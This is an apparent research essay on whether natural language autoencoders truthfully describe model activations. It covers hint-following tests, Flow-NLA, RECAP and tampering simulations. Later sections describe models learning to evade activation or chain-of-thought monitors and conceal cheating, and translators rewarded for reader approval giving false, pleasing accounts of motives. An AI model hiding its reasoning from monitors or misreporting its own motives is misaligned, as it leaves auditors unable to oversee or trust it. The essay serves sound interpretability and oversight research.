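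The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. Before some questions, the prompt contained a hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. In one example the correct answer was A, but Qwen chose B without a hint. It switched to D when the professor favoured D, and stayed with B when the professor favoured B. Qwen gave the professor's answer in both hinted transcripts, but the run without the hint, which no reader saw, shows that the hint changed its answer only in the first.

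Readers had to choose between two accounts of the model's answer, that it came from the hint or that it came from the model's own knowledge. A reader who knew the subject could cheat by choosing the first account whenever the hint was wrong. Doing only this would score 0.82 on one of the two question sets, so Denamganaï also scored the readers on questions where every hint was wrong.

No method using the NLA's descriptions gained more than 8% for either model. None of the descriptions from just before the answer, 465 for Qwen and 630 for Gemma, mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and that an answer was coming. Yet a simple probe on the same activations could often detect whether the hint had changed the answer. Its AUROC on the two question sets was 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma.

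The probe was trained on labelled examples, and for Qwen, Denamganaï chose the position where it worked best out of nine, which somewhat inflates that result. But the information was in the activation and was missing from the English descriptions. An auditor who trusted the descriptions would conclude that the model was just answering a question.

Reading descriptions from elsewhere in the prompt would have helped only a little. Qwen's descriptions at the last word of the hint did echo the hint, but they did so whether or not it later changed the answer, so an auditor could learn that the model had registered the hint but not that it had followed it. The descriptions in Anthropic's even-number test were more informative because they mentioned the reward. Claude Opus 4.6, the model in that test, is far larger than these two, and its NLA may be better. But even there, the evidence that the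 reward mattered came from removing it and from editing the descriptions.

### Enough information is not a true description

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld similarly argue, on philosophical grounds, that a description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still be false about it. They imagine a description that makes two claims: a certain state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and it represents the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first claim identifies the state and may be all that the reconstructor needs. The second characterises the state by describing what it does. If someone replaced the second claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words moved the rebuilt vector.

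Unlike reconstruction, an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 tested whether researchers had interpreted a feature correctly. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that a feature for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about what the feature did, the replacement should have failed.

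Anthropic's edited descriptions look like a counterexample. Changing "reward" to "penalty" produced a vector that made Claude choose odd numbers more often, so the words about motive affected both the reconstruction and Claude's behavior. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit only selected a different region of activation space. Claude may have responded as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized, and that wouldn't show that the original state was a belief about rewards.

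The reply is only partly convincing. They conclude that the score is "completely insensitive" to the characterising part of a description, but the edit shows that such words can affect the reconstruction, as they concede elsewhere. The experiment would also expose the swapped words, which a reconstruction score can't do. If an NLA used "reward" to mean penalty and vice versa, the same kind of edit would have pushed Claude in the opposite direction. The result is therefore good evidence that this NLA's reconstructor uses the two words in their ordinary senses.

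A successful edit is weaker evidence that the verbalizer's original sentence was true. Suppose an NLA describes a model as calm when nothing in the activation corresponds to calm. Changing "calm" to "angry" might still produce a vector that makes the model write angrily. An auditor wants to know whether the activation supported the original description, but the edit only tests what the reconstructor does with a word.

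Anthropic's other evidence came from deleting claims. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction most, and deleting claims that were false and unrelated to the text harmed it least. Šekrst and Geld argue that one would expect this order if the score rewards closeness to the right region, since true claims are usually the closest. They also point out that every claim in the test was about the text, so the test provides no evidence about claims of motive or intention.

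One proposal is for NLAs to report identifying and characterising claims in separate fields. An auditor could then edit a characterising claim and check whether the rebuilt vector changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the auditor can add the difference between the two rebuilt vectors to the model's activations and check whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. This seems practical, because Anthropic has already used the same technique.

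Their other proposal, to use the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum for uncheckable ones, is less well founded. They admit that nothing guarantees the two rates are related. Anthropic found claims about themes far more reliable than claims about names, and a claim about motive might be as reliable as either, or less reliable than both.

Šekrst and Geld also describe an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and the researchers secretly handed them the other photograph. Many people didn't notice and gave fluent reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers could catch the mistake because they had recorded the original choice. Denamganaï's run without the hint provides a similar record, but an auditor looking for an unknown motive usually has none.

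### Crediting a description for what it rules out

The most direct fix would be to include competing accounts in the training and give an NLA a higher reward when its description supports a true account over a false one. Denamganaï suggests this but hasn't tried it. The training would also need accounts known to be true, which are easy to get for the topic of a conversation but hard to get for a motive.

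Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the reconstruction task instead. An ordinary reconstructor produces a single vector for each description. When a description fits several activations, its best output is their average, so useful information in the description may not improve the reconstruction.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, and always has length 1. The word "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But left and right cancel out, so their average is zero, the same as the average of all four. If the rebuilt vector must also have length 1, then

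lowest average error = 2 − 2 × ‖average activation‖ = 2

with or without the word. Ordinary training gives the verbalizer no credit for writing "horizontal", although it is true and halves the possibilities.

Lek and colleagues' method, Flow-NLA, has the reconstructor model the whole range of activations that a description allows. The reconstructor receives the description together with a noisy copy of the activation:

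noisy copy = *a* × activation + *b* × noise, where *a*² + *b*² = 1

It then has to work out what the noise was. If the noisy copy lies halfway between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" shows that the original was "right". The verbalizer gets a larger reward for descriptions that reduce the error over a wide range of noise levels. In this example, the reward for "horizontal" is about ln 2, or 0.69, because the word halves the number of possibilities.

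One experiment compared Flow-NLA with ordinary training on three models. A language model checked each claim in a description against the source text and counted the description's writing faults, such as contradictions and repetition. It also used the description alone to answer questions about the text, such as its topic or tense.

| Model | Training | Claims the text doesn't support | Writing faults per description | Questions answered correctly |
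|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA produces a smaller share of unsupported claims than ordinary training, with little loss of usefulness, but most of its claims still lack support. It mainly prevents that share from rising. Ordinary training raised it by up to 11 points from its level after the warm start, while Flow-NLA kept it close to that level or below. Most of the unsupported claims were evidently already present after the warm start.

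It isn't clear why the method reduces confabulation, since it still rewards any text that helps predict the activation, whether or not the text is true. Lek and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they ran the two kinds of NLA differently, so it is hard to attribute the reduction to the new reward alone. The relabelling argument applies here too, because a reconstructor that swapped "reward" and "penalty" back before removing the noise would get the same reward.

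One of their measurements complicates Denamganaï's bleak result. They paired texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", then asked the judge, "Who lent the book?" After the warm start, the judge typically gave the right answer about two to three times as much probability when shown the correct description as when shown the paired text's description. A few hundred updates of ordinary training raised this ratio to between three and eleven. Reconstruction can therefore teach a verbalizer to include some details that distinguish similar texts.

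The two tests are not directly comparable, because the description of the paired text may mislead the judge, which makes the correct description look better. An activation may also hold more detail about a sentence the model has just read than about a long conversation. Even for a single sentence, a description can get the details badly wrong. For a text that gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, a Qwen description contained "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". A reader could guess that the sentence was about someone's real name, but not what the name was.

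### Training the model to be readable

A better translator can't recover a detail that the activation doesn't hold. Dingeto therefore trained the model being translated, after two other repairs had failed. One rewarded the verbalizer for making claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward rose, but a separate audit found that the reconstruction depended on the claims no more than before, because the verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange sentences in ways that raised its score. The other repair pulled the model's activations towards their own reconstructions, which erased details that probes could previously read.

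The method that worked, called RECAP, adds simple predictors to one layer while the language model trains. Each has to read a chosen fact from the activation:

total loss = language-model loss + *w* × predictors' errors

The language model therefore has to store those facts so that a simple formula can extract them. Dingeto tested the result with new probes, in case the model and the original predictors had come to share an encoding that other probes couldn't read.

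In the template stories, new probes could read every chosen fact, and new NLAs stated nearly all of them correctly, with no private codes. The results were more modest with Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text, where the chosen facts were whether particular words had appeared in the preceding passage. About 45% of the words the new verbalizer named had appeared there, compared with 6% for a model without RECAP, but the new verbalizer named only 29% of the words it should have. A probe was more dependable, ranking the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP.

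Dingeto then simulated someone tampering with the descriptions. A program replaced a true word with whichever false one gave the best reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the usual score penalty for the lie. The probe still detected the lies with an AUROC of 0.952, while a probe on the model without RECAP did no better than chance. An auditor choosing between a good reconstruction score and such a probe should trust the probe.

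The protection covers only what the developer chose in advance, and RECAP gave no advantage for words outside that list. This protection wears off within a few hundred steps of further training unless the predictors stay in place. A model can also store a fact without using it. When Dingeto altered the chosen content inside the model, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

The biggest obstacle for auditors is choosing which facts to test a translation against. A program can label whether a word appeared in a passage, but nobody has a reliable way to label whether a capable model intends to mislead its grader. Similarly, the owners of the diamond vault had no reliable way to tell whether the diamond was still there.

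### When someone gains from a false translation

The model being translated gained nothing from false claims in any of these experiments. Its weights stay fixed while the NLA trains, so it can't learn to influence the result. The secret-keeping models that Blasi Núñez and colleagues studied had learned to hide a word in their replies, but they weren't rewarded for hiding it from a translator. Dingeto's tampering program edited the text from outside the model. No experiment has yet turned up in which a model gains from a false translation of its own activations.

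Training a model against translations of its activations may make those translations misleading. Dingeto cites research in which optimisation produced activations that evaded monitors, and another study in which training a model against a monitor of its chain of thought taught it to conceal its cheating. Suppose a developer penalised a model whenever its translated activations mentioned cheating. The model could avoid the penalty by cheating less, or by carrying out the same plan with activations that the verbalizer describes as harmless. Mentions of cheating would fall in either case, so the developer couldn't tell from the translations which had happened.

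Rewarding the translator for pleasing its readers would create a different problem. No test of this has turned up either, but the likely effect follows from how NLAs train. Suppose the verbalizer's reward were

reward = β × reader's rating − reconstruction error

where β sets how much the rating counts. In an invented case, the true description "is trying to satisfy a grader" has an error of 0.18 and a rating of 0.4 out of 1. The false description "is trying to help the user" has an error of 0.20 and a rating of 0.9. The false one wins whenever β is above 0.02 ÷ 0.5, or 0.04. When two descriptions reconstruct equally well, any positive β is enough. The false claim would then be there because readers like it, which makes it deception by the translator rather than confabulation.

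Readers would presumably give lower ratings for mistakes they could see, such as a wrong name, so claims about the text might well become more accurate. But readers can't check claims about motives, so they would give higher ratings to the ones that matched what they already expected, much as the vault's human simulator answers with what people would believe. Auditors could then be worse off than they are with today's NLAs, whose obvious errors at least give people a reason to be careful.

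Denamganaï's hint questions would allow a fair test of whether training on readers' ratings makes a verbalizer more misleading. Researchers could train one verbalizer with the ratings and another without, then have both describe answers that the hint is known to have changed. If the first more often attributed those answers to the model's own knowledge, training on the ratings would have made it more misleading.
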